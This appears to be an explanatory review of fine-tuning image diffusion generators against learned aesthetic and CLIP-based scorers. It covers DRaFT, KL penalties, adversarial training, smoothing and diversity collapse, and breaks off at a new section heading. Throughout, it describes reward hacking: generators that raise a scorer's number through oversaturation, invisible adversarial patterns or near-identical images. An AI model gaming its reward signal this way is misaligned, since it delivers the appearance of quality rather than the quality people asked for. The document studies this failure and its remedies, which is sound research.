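# Optimizing image generators against aesthetic and CLIP scorers, ordinary and adversarially robust

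## How a generator is optimized against a scorer, and what makes a scorer robust

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt. Developers first train it on a large collection of captioned images, then often adjust it to produce pictures that people like better or that match the prompt more closely. People cannot rate every trial picture by hand, so a second neural network, the scorer, rates them instead. It takes an image, with or without its prompt, and returns a number. Developers then change the generator, or a single picture, to make that number as large as possible.

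The score is only a proxy for what people want. With enough optimization, it keeps rising while the images become oversaturated, repetitive, distorted or meaningless. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. One possible remedy is a robust scorer, meaning one whose score cannot change much when the image changes slightly.

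### From noise to image

Most of these generators are diffusion models. In training, the network receives images with random noise mixed in and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the sampler starts with an array of pure noise, $x_T$, and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, as *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes. That paper's experiments use 50 steps. The network also receives the prompt as input at every step. Many generators, including Stable Diffusion, do all this on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

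Newer generators mostly use a variant called flow matching, which Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*. A partly noised image is a mixture $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$ of a clean image $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the difference $\epsilon - x_0$. To generate an image for a prompt $c$, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the equation $dx_t/dt = v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ backwards to the finished image at $t=0$. Sampling adds no further randomness, so the image is a deterministic function of the starting noise and the prompt, as Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*. All the variety among images for one prompt comes from different draws of that noise.

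A scorer is differentiable if one can compute how much a very small change in each pixel would change its output. Neural networks are generally differentiable, and backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one pass by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input. These derivatives form the reward gradient, the direction in which to change the pixels to raise the score fastest. Since the generator is also differentiable, the calculation can continue backwards through the decoder and the denoising steps to the starting noise or the generator's weights.

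### How the scorers are built

Several common scorers start from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for text, and training brings the lists of matching images and captions close together. The CLIP score of an image for a prompt is the cosine similarity of their lists (the cosine of the angle between them). It measures how well the image matches the prompt, not how good the image looks.

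The LAION aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt altogether. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes how LAION, the group behind a large open image collection, trained it on ratings from people who said how much they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The second version drew on 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs. Its input is the CLIP image features and not the pixels. Schuhmann also tried small networks with nonlinear layers, some of which had slightly lower error, and kept a linear model because its ranking of images looked better to the eye. The code agrees: IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* contains five linear layers in a row with the activation functions between them commented out. A chain of linear layers is itself linear, so the whole predictor amounts to

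$$s(x) = w \cdot z(x) + b,$$

where $z(x)$ is the CLIP feature list scaled to length 1. The top score goes to any image whose features point along $w$, whatever it depicts.

Other scorers learn from choices between two pictures for the same prompt. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, set up a web application where users typed prompts and picked the better of two results, and fine-tuned a larger CLIP model on 583,747 such examples. The score is the inner product of the text and image features times a learned constant. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, collected 798,090 choices from paid annotators and fine-tuned CLIP in a similar way on the 645,090 of them that they had set aside for training; the result is HPSv2. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, preferred BLIP, another vision-language network, as their base.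 Their scorer, ImageReward, combines text and image features through cross-attention, a layer that relates parts of one input to parts of the other, and a small network then produces the number. They trained it on comparisons from a pool of 136,892, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x_{\text{better}}, c) - r(x_{\text{worse}}, c)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts the difference in scores into a probability. This loss constrains only differences between scores for the same prompt.

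On Kirstain and colleagues' test set, PickScore agreed with the user's choice 70.5% of the time and human experts did so 68.0% of the time. The experts did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt, which helps explain their lower score. The aesthetic predictor reached 56.8%, the same as random guessing under the test's scoring rule, which gives partial credit for ties. All of these figures come from images that generators produce in ordinary use, so they are weak evidence of how well the scorers predict human choices between images made to raise the score.

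By 2026 developers of large image models had largely turned to scorers made from vision-language models, which can answer questions about images in words. In *HPSv3*, an early example, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL and collected 1.17 million comparisons. For Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned separate models to grade prompt alignment, aesthetics and portraits. Tencent's *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes four scorers, for alignment, aesthetics, rendered text and visual naturalness. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still lists the older CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 among the widely used scorers.

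Changing the base model has not removed the weaknesses. Su and colleagues tested HPSv3 on Winoground, whose captions arrange the same things differently. It scored 66.9%, while the general-purpose Qwen model that they treat as its starting point scored 83.4%; chance is 50%. Fine-tuning on preferences had reduced the model's ability to tell what is in the picture. *DRM* (2026) adds that the usual vision-language models still process images with a CLIP-style encoder, which keeps the meaning of a scene but loses much of its structural detail.

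### Where the optimization acts

The most direct approach is to optimize the pixels themselves. It starts from noise or a photograph, computes the reward gradient, moves every pixel a little along it, and repeats. Because this approach uses no generator, nothing keeps the result close to a natural picture.

A search over the starting noise keeps the generator's weights fixed and looks for an $x_T$ that leads to a high-scoring image. DOODL, which Clark and colleagues discuss, does this by backpropagating through the whole sampling process. Because every candidate comes from the original generator, the search can't reach many of the images that a search over pixels could. The noise may still drift away from values typical of the generator's training. The search has to start again for each prompt.

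Guidance steers the image at each denoising step. In classifier guidance, the sampler adds a classifier's gradient to the generator's prediction, which moves the image towards the desired class. But the intermediate images are noisy, and ordinary classifiers are trained on clean ones. Clark and colleagues mention two workarounds. The classifier can be trained on noisy images, which rules out off-the-shelf networks, or it can be applied to a one-step estimate of the clean image, which is blurry early in sampling.

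Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights $\theta$. In Clark and colleagues' notation the goal is to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\,r(\text{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\,\big],$$

the average score over prompts and starting noise. The cost falls in training, and afterwards every picture comes out changed at no extra expense. Because all prompts share the same weights, a habit that the generator acquires on the training prompts, good or bad, can carry over to others. Developers often subtract a KL penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$, a cost on how far the tuned generator's output distribution moves from the original's. The factor $\beta$ sets how heavily the cost counts.

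Another method, best-of-$n$ selection, changes nothing about how images are generated. It samples $n$ images and keeps the one with the highest score, so it can only return an image that the original generator already produces.

### With and without the reward gradient

Fine-tuning can use the scorer in two ways. Reward-gradient methods differentiate $r$ with respect to the image and backpropagate the result through the denoising steps into the weights, so a single image provides a derivative for every pixel. Examples are DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, and ReFL, which Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward.

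Policy-gradient methods, which come from reinforcement learning, use only the score. They treat the denoising steps as a series of random decisions, generate several pictures, and make the decisions behind the better-scoring ones more likely. In GRPO, the version common in 2026, the generator produces a group of images for one prompt, and image $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

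where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Images above the mean become more probable and images below it less so. A deterministic sampler has no probabilities to adjust, so Flow-GRPO, the adaptation to flow matching, adds noise at each step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of images. Its drawback, as Zhang and Liu put it, is that a group can teach only what its samples differ in. If all the pictures for a prompt fail in the same way, the scores contain no hint of what success would look like. The advantage is that the scorer need not be differentiable. An object detector's count or a person's verdict will do.

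These differences may affect how easily each method exploits a scorer. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier hypothesis that reward-gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the gradient. A small calculation shows why that is plausible for at least one kind of failure.

### Why tiny changes can move a score

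Take an invented scorer that multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the products, $s(x) = w \cdot x$. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values, each between 0 and 1. Let every weight be either +0.001 or −0.001. Now raise each value by 1/255 where its weight is positive and lower it by 1/255 where its weight is negative. That is the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and no one would see it. Each value adds only 0.001/255, about 0.000004, to the score, but all the additions have the same sign:

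$$786{,}432 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 3.1.$$

On a scale from 1 to 10 this is a third of the whole range.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a model's output. In a linear model, if each pixel value changes by the same small amount in the direction that raises the score, the total effect grows in proportion to the number of values. The same step therefore raises the score less for a smaller image. Deep networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly over very small steps, so the same method works on them.

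The direction of the changes matters as much as their size. If each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.0035, nearly 900 times less than when every change matches the sign of its weight. Camera grain or mild compression would therefore hardly affect the score, and the scorer would look stable in ordinary testing. The matching pattern is one of an astronomical number of sign patterns, but the reward gradient gives it at once. A policy-gradient method has to infer it from differences between the scores of whole pictures, which is far slower. This supports the hypothesis that Hong and colleagues cite, though only for invisible patterns of this sort. A policy-gradient method can find a bias towards bright colours quite easily, since some of its sampled pictures will be brighter than others.

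### What makes a scorer robust

An image altered in this way is an adversarial example, an input changed so that a network's output shifts greatly although a person sees little or no relevant change. Researchers make this precise by fixing a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes. A typical choice, given in *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023), is the set of all perturbations $\delta$ that change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

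Adversarial training builds such changes into the training of the network. In Ganz and Elad's notation it solves, approximately,

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \; \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the scorer $f$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its error on image $x$ with correct answer $y$. The inner maximization searches for the change in $\Delta$ that makes the error largest, usually by taking several gradient steps and returning to $\Delta$ if a step leaves it. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put the problem in this form, which specifies exactly what the network should withstand and excludes changes outside $\Delta$.

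For the linear scorer, the worst change of size $\varepsilon$ per value shifts the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which is 3.1 in the example. Training against this change penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. For many small weights, the penalty outweighs their contribution to accuracy, so training discards them and the scorer has to rely on fewer, stronger regularities in the images. Discarding these weights usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

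Randomized smoothing leaves the formula for training alone and changes how one uses the network. It replaces the output on one image by the average output over many noisy copies:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+n)\big].$$

This average can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so in practice one estimates it by sampling noisy copies. A larger noise level $\sigma$ makes the network more robust but less accurate, because the noise also hides detail that the network needs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that if a classifier returns its most frequent answer under noise, no perturbation below a computable size can change that answer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they certified 49% accuracy against every perturbation with a Euclidean length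 under 0.5. Their guarantee applies to a choice among classes and does not transfer directly to a scorer with an open-ended scale.

Smoothing does not help the invented scorer. The noise averages to zero, so the smoothed version of $w \cdot x$ is again $w \cdot x$, and the invisible pattern still raises the score by 3.1. In general, the gradient of the smoothed score is the average of the gradients at the noisy copies, which cancels components that vary from copy to copy and keeps those common to all of them. Smoothing therefore helps where a network's gradient is erratic, while adversarial training can also reduce a weakness that is the same for every input.

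Adversarial training and smoothing both aim to keep a network's output stable, but they matter for image generation because of a side effect called perceptually aligned gradients. An ordinary network's input gradient looks like noise, whereas researchers have found that the gradient of a network made robust by either technique tends to show features that a person associates with the target. Stability alone does not guarantee this, because a scorer that returned the same number for every image would be perfectly robust but give the generator no gradient to follow.

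### Adversarial noise, learned tastes and diversity collapse

Reward hacking takes at least three forms, and robustness affects some much more than others. The first is adversarial noise, which the linear example showed. Patterns that mean nothing to a person raise the score, whether they stay invisible or build up into visible static. Robust training targets this failure. A held-out scorer, one not used in the optimization, will often expose it, because a pattern fitted to one network's weights usually has a weaker effect on another network.

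In the second form, the scorer gives too much credit to a feature that a person can plainly see, or fails to penalize a visible defect. Hong and colleagues observed vivid and eventually oversaturated colours in a generator trained on HPS, the family to which HPSv2 belongs. They also assembled 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with visible faults such as distorted objects, and checked which image each scorer rated higher. HPS rated the clean image higher in 108 pairs, slightly more than half, and the aesthetic predictor in only 84. ImageReward did so in 133, with seven ties. Distorted objects and oversaturated colours are changes far too large to fall within $\Delta$, and adversarial training keeps the original labels, so if the raters preferred strong colours, a robust scorer will learn to favour them too. A held-out scorer is a weak check here, since it may overrate the same features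 or miss the same defects.

Diversity collapse is the form in which the generator produces nearly the same high-scoring image every time, as Clark and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned on the aesthetic predictor. Each picture may look fine on its own, so one has to compare pictures from different starting noise to notice it. The cause lies in the objective more than in the scorer. The average score $J(\theta)$ is highest when every draw of noise leads to whichever image scores best for the prompt, and this would hold even for a scorer that matched human judgment perfectly. A KL penalty does act on this problem. With it, the ideal solution becomes

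$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta},$$

which favours high-scoring images but keeps some probability on everything the original generator could produce. As $\beta$ shrinks, the distribution narrows towards the top-scoring image again.

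## Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion through the scorer's gradient

DRaFT, short for Direct Reward Fine-Tuning, maximizes the average score $J(\theta)$ by gradient ascent on the generator's weights. In 2023 Clark and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several scorers, including the aesthetic predictor, CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2. On the aesthetic predictor, it raised scores more than 200 times faster than the policy-gradient methods of the time. Later work on reward hacking in image generators often uses DRaFT for comparison.

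### From the score back to the weights

In each training step the generator produces an image in 50 denoising steps, and backpropagation carries the reward gradient back to the weights. Let $F_t$ be the denoising step that turns $x_t$ into $x_{t-1}$, and count the decoder as part of the scorer $r$. The derivative with respect to the weights is

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\;\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\;\frac{\partial F_t(x_t;\theta)}{\partial \theta}.$$

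All denoising steps share the same weights, so each one contributes a term to the gradient. The middle factor is a product of $t-1$ matrices, one for each step after step $t$.

Keeping everything this calculation needs in memory is expensive. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), which introduced a closely related method called AlignProp, put the requirement at about 1 terabyte for a single image, against 20 gigabytes for ordinary training. Clark and colleagues saved memory in two ways. Gradient checkpointing stores only the input to each denoising step and recomputes the rest on the way back. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a layer's original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

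$$h = W_0x + BAx,$$

and training adjusts only $A$ and $B$.

A variant called DRaFT-K keeps only the terms with $t \le K$, from the last $K$ denoising steps. This saves computation, and it also raised the score. After 10,000 updates on HPSv2, the generator averaged 0.3033 with all 50 steps in the gradient, 0.3431 with ten, 0.3500 with five and 0.3467 with one. The long product of matrices probably explains the lower score with all 50 steps. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient's size exploded as $K$ grew, and that capping its length before each update narrowed the gap in score but did not close it. For $K$ above 30, the gradient was nearly perpendicular to the one from the last step alone.

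DRaFT-1 computes its gradient through only the final sampling step, but the LoRA weights it trains are applied at every step and change the whole image. When Clark and colleagues applied these weights only near the end of sampling, the images didn't change substantially unless the weights were active for the last 10 to 20 steps.

The low-variance version, DRaFT-LV, adds up several gradients from each finished image. For each gradient, it adds a little fresh noise to the image, as much as there would be before the last denoising step, removes it with the generator and scores the result. Using two noised copies per image made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1, with roughly 10% more computation.

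ReFL, the older method from the ImageReward paper, stops at a randomly chosen late step, jumps from there to an estimate of the clean image, and scores the estimate. The gradient passes through only that one jump. If the chosen step is always the final one, ReFL and DRaFT-1 are the same algorithm. AlignProp first backpropagated through the full chain, and within two training epochs the model produced the same image whatever the prompt. To fix this, AlignProp drew $K$ at random between 0 and 50 for each update. In 2025 *You Only Look One Step* still used both random truncation and last-step-only training as baselines.

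### What the runs produced

The simplest experiment paired the aesthetic predictor with 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. A run made 2,000 updates, each using four images, and took about an hour and a half on four Google TPU chips. The images improved at first, but with more training the methods collapsed to very similar high-scoring images.

Optimizing for CLIP similarity worked no better. For the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the score rose, but image quality declined after many steps. Clark and colleagues tried this only briefly and reported a training curve and sample images but no human ratings.

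The largest DRaFT runs used HPSv2. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 0.2695 on the test prompts, and DRaFT-LV raised this to 0.3536. On the same benchmark, a varied group of other generators scored between 0.2355 (GLIDE) and 0.2786. Fine-tuning raised the score by about twice the width of that range. The tuned images are therefore well outside the range in which HPSv2's training data could provide much evidence about what people prefer.

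A generator that Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore in the same way reached 0.2870 on HPSv2. It beat all the other generators in the comparison, so some of what raises PickScore also raises HPSv2. But its gain was only a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. The remaining four fifths could come from qualities that only HPSv2 rewards, from exploiting its errors, or simply from training on the same score used for evaluation, and the numbers alone can't separate these explanations. The images provide some further evidence. Training on HPSv2 made them more colourful and less photorealistic, and Clark and colleagues described unselected samples from both generators as overfitted, with reduced diversity.

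Fine-tuning also helped the generator follow some prompts. When prompted for a raccoon washing dishes, a generator trained on a weighted mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor nearly always showed the raccoon doing so, while the original model did less than half the time. However, the fine-tuned generator sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt called for a simple drawing.

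One of Clark and colleagues' targets used a differentiable version of the JPEG algorithm instead of a neural network, and rewarded images for losing as much as possible under compression. Long training produced harsh, fine-grained texture, a loss of recognizable content and an octopus with more than eight arms. JPEG has no learned weights to exploit, and the images really were hard to compress. The problem was entirely the choice of target, so making a scorer robust would not have helped.

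### Can a diffusion model's output be adversarial?

One of Clark and colleagues' experiments bears on whether a generator trained on natural pictures can produce adversarial examples, or whether the denoising steps and decoder that every output passes through prevent this. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on prompts such as "mouse" until a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, would label the results "cat". The reward was the log of the probability the classifier assigned to "cat". The animals kept most of their shape but acquired cat-like texture, which Clark and colleagues attributed to the classifier's known tendency to judge by texture more than by shape.

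They showed example pictures but gave no success rate, so one can't say how often the generator fooled the classifier. Where it did, the classifier took a mouse-shaped animal with cat fur for a cat, so the generator's output can mislead a network. A strict adversarial example, however, requires that a person see little or no relevant change, and cat fur is both visible and relevant to whether something is a cat. The result is closer to a learned taste, in which the scorer gives too much weight to a real feature.

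An invisible pattern may also have contributed. The experiment didn't test for one, for example by checking whether the pictures were still classified as "cat" after a slight blur or by a second classifier. Nothing in the architecture obviously rules out such a pattern. In the earlier linear example, one fixed pattern raises the score of every image, and a generator could learn to add a fixed pattern to every image it produces.

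More recently, in *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a fast two-step generator of ImageNet pictures to raise their CLIP similarity to "red", "Picasso" or "watercolor". The generator works directly on pixels, without a decoder. When they took the gradient through the last step alone, pictures of a bullfinch kept their content but lost sharpness and picked up red shadows, cubic shapes and patchy textures, which they call "adversarial artifacts that exploit CLIP features". When they took the gradient through both steps, the generator coloured everything red. Again, the changes are visible and have some connection to the word. In both papers, then, the networks responded to superficial cues for the target, and neither paper shows a tuned diffusion model raising a score through meaningless noise.

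### Holding the generator back

Clark and colleagues tried several ways to reduce overfitting to the scorer. They compared three of them by training on HPSv2 and using PickScore as a held-out scorer.

LoRA scaling multiplies the added weights by a constant $\alpha$ below 1, so that a layer computes $W_0x + \alpha BAx$. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original generator and at $\alpha = 1$ the tuned one. Scaling requires no extra computation, and one can choose $\alpha$ after training. Early stopping uses an earlier checkpoint from the run. The third remedy is a KL penalty, approximated by the squared difference between the noise predictions of the tuned and the original generator at the last denoising step. Each penalty strength needs a separate training run. LoRA scaling preserved PickScore best, and the showcase images used $\alpha = 0.75$.

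HPSv2 and PickScore are similar, though, since both were made by fine-tuning the same kind of CLIP model on people's choices. This test would not reveal a fault that neither scorer detects.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gave a partial justification for LoRA scaling. Near the tuned weights, treat the training loss as a quadratic bowl. Adding a penalty of strength $a$ on the distance from the original weights, measured along the bowl's own curvature, then moves the minimum to exactly the point that LoRA scaling reaches with

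$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+a}.$$

A factor of 0.75 corresponds to $a = 1/3$. The derivation requires the loss to stay quadratic all the way back to the original weights, which is a strong assumption after thousands of updates.

The ranking was less clear when Jena and colleagues compared the remedies by diversity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL, LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty for generators trained on PickScore, but the KL penalty tended to do better for those trained on HPSv2. In Jacq and colleagues' experiments with fast generators, adding the squared-difference penalty gave much better images than LoRA alone.

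Clark and colleagues tried two more ways to prevent diversity collapse. They first applied dropout to the aesthetic predictor, switching off randomly chosen units each time the network ran. Even with 95% of the units off, the images converged. They then added a reward for differences between images in the same batch, measured either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to measure visual difference. A large weight on the LPIPS term made the images more varied, but the aesthetic score fell and the pictures looked overly stylized. Of all these remedies, only dropout changed the scorer itself, which reward flattening later did in a different way.

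### Why the images converge

Clark and colleagues wrote that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards". Jena and colleagues disagree, arguing that collapse follows from maximizing an average score, no matter which scorer is used.

Their argument treats the generator as free to assign any probabilities $p(x)$ to images for a given prompt. The average score is $\int p(x)\,r(x)\,dx$, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose some probability sits on an image whose score is below the maximum. Moving it to the top-scoring image raises the average. The process ends only when all the probability sits on

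$$x^* = \arg\max_x r(x).$$

If several images share the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal, so the fine-tuned model could still produce some variety. Jena and colleagues assume that the scorer has no plateau at its maximum, which leaves at most a few isolated images with that score.

The dropout result follows because averaging a score over all the random ways of switching units off gives another fixed score, $\tilde r(x)$, which has its own top-scoring image. The argument also fits the animal prompts. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so the best image for "horse" is also the best for "rabbit", and an unconstrained generator would draw it for both. A real generator is constrained, especially under LoRA, and training stops long before the optimum. The proof therefore shows which direction training pushes the generator, but not how far a particular run will go.

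The argument convincingly explains the loss of diversity, but not why the winning image looks bad. If the scorer matched human judgment perfectly, the one image left for each prompt would be the one people judged best. Jena and colleagues count "overly saturated textures" as reward hacking, but their proof does not explain them. The quality of $x^*$ depends on the scorer, so Clark and colleagues' diagnosis still holds for poor image quality.

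In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) distinguish two failures, semantic collapse and diversity collapse. They examined four checkpoints as DRaFT-1 raised the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The images gradually stopped matching their prompts and turned into abstract textures, and their HPSv2 and ImageReward scores fell. The textures and backgrounds also grew more alike. Some loss of content is unsurprising because the aesthetic predictor never sees the prompt. But it also rated abstract texture above an attractive picture of an animal, which is an error even if only aesthetic quality counts.

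If part of the damage comes from the scorer, a better scorer should reduce it. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim et al., 2024) supports this. It compares several scorers with human annotations and finds frequent disagreement, with overoptimization most notable when the scorer agrees poorly with people. Its method, TextNorm, adjusts the score by the scorer's confidence, estimated from a set of prompts that contrast in meaning with the original. Generators tuned on the adjusted scores won twice as many human comparisons for text-image alignment as those tuned on the unadjusted ones. The contrast should help most against features that raise an image's score for every prompt, such as strong colour, but a pattern fitted to one prompt could still raise the adjusted score.

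### What a KL penalty lets through

The earlier formula for the ideal solution under a KL penalty takes only a few lines to derive. Fix a prompt, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the original generator's distribution. The penalized objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right].$$

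The denominator does not add up to 1 over all images. Call its sum $Z$ and define $p^*(x) = p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$. The objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum. For any two images $a$ and $b$,

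$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

Suppose that one in a million of the original generator's images is adversarial and scores 3 points more than the rest, about what the invisible pattern gained in the linear example. For simplicity, assume that all other images have the same score. At $\beta = 1$, the advantage multiplies the odds of an adversarial image by $e^3 \approx 20$, to about 0.00002. At $\beta = 0.2$, it multiplies them by $e^{15}$, or 3.3 million, to about 3.3 to 1, so more than three quarters of the output is adversarial.

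The share of adversarial images rises abruptly as $\beta$ falls, from about 2% of the output at $\beta = 0.3$ to half at $\beta = 3/\ln(10^6) \approx 0.22$. This rise can't be detected from the diversity of the ordinary images, which remain varied. Even at $\beta = 0.2$, an ordinary image is only 1.6 times as likely as one that scores 0.1 lower. A penalty strong enough to keep the generator varied can therefore be too weak to keep adversarial images out.

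A scorer that resists the attack reduces the advantage, which is the other part of the exponent. If it cut the advantage from 3 points to 1, the odds at $\beta = 0.2$ would drop from 3.3 to about 0.00015.

The result also depends on the assumed probability of one in a million. If the original generator produces garish colours once in a hundred images and the scorer overrates them by the same 3 points, they take over as soon as $\beta$ falls below 0.65. If the fine grain of an image instead went up or down at random in each of 786,432 values, the complete invisible pattern would have a probability of $2^{-786{,}432}$, and no usable $\beta$ would be low enough for it to take over. In this idealized setting, a KL penalty is far better at excluding precisely specified noise than at restraining visible exaggerations such as garish colours.

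But no one can compute the exact penalty for a diffusion model, so Jena and colleagues replaced it with an upper bound, the sum over the denoising steps of squared differences in predicted noise. They took the gradient through only the last steps. The best penalty strength varied greatly between generators. With PickScore as the target, SDXL gave good images at a strength of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. Each strength they tried took 32 hours of computation on an H100 GPU.

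A penalty in the objective doesn't guarantee that training finds the optimum, either. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the penalty acts only on images the generator currently produces. Once a kind of image stops appearing, nothing pulls the generator back towards it.

Kang and colleagues' comparison of their method, SQDF, with an earlier one, SEIKO, illustrates how much the training method matters. Both use the reward gradient and a KL penalty. In this test, each could query the aesthetic predictor only a limited number of times and had to learn a substitute scorer from the scores it returned. One version of SEIKO reached an aesthetic score of 7.80, but its ImageReward score was −1.69. The matching version of SQDF scored 7.87 and 1.14, and its images were about twice as varied by one of the two diversity measures. SQDF applies the gradient to one denoising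 step at a time, gives less weight to the early steps, where its estimate of the final image is poor, and reuses images from earlier in training.

Jena and colleagues preferred to leave training alone and intervene during sampling. They observed that the early denoising steps settle which of many possible compositions a picture will have, while the late ones fill in detail. Their Annealed Importance Guidance mixes the predictions of the two generators, starting with the original and shifting gradually to the tuned one:

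$$\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}(x_t,t) + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_\theta(x_t,t),$$

where $\gamma$ falls from 1 at the start of sampling to 0 at the end. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred the results to plain DRaFT for both diversity and quality. Agreement with the prompt barely improved. The method assumes that every composition has a high-scoring version close by, which is plausible for changes of style and less so for the number or arrangement of objects.

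### Comparisons from 2025 on the aesthetic score

By 2025 researchers could raise the aesthetic score further than DRaFT with less visible damage. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 animal prompts with DAV, which alternates between two phases. In the search phase, it samples several candidates at each denoising step, steers them with the reward gradient, and favours the ones that seem to lead to high scores. In the training phase, the generator learns to reproduce the images that the search found by maximizing their likelihood. This penalizes the generator for leaving out any of those images, whereas direct maximization of $J(\theta)$ favours concentrating on the best one.

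The table gives averages over three runs. Diversity is the mean LPIPS distance between images, and ImageReward serves as a held-out scorer.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS, a search with the weights unchanged | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

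Lee and colleagues took the DRaFT figures from its last checkpoint before over-optimization, so the figures exclude the method's worst failure. DRaFT's ImageReward score also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.64.

DRaFT and DAS reached the same aesthetic score, but DAS kept all of the original diversity and improved on ImageReward, while DRaFT lost heavily on both. Both used the same scorer, so the difference must come from how each method searched for high-scoring images. The aesthetic predictor evidently gives scores of 7 or 8 to many varied images that match their prompts, and fine-tuning the weights with its gradient tends to miss them. These results are little evidence about higher scores, where there may be no good images left to find.

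DAV and SQDF share some authors, so their results are not fully independent. Both papers also measure quality mainly with other scorers. ImageReward is an imperfect measure, since it often missed visible faults in Hong and colleagues' test.

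## Reinforcement learning on the same scorers without their gradients

DRaFT has to differentiate the scorer, but policy-gradient methods need only its score, so developers can train a generator without the reward gradient. Reward hacking can still occur, and generators trained on scores alone have produced noise, oversaturated colours, near-identical pictures and garbled captions that a scorer rated as correct.

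### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

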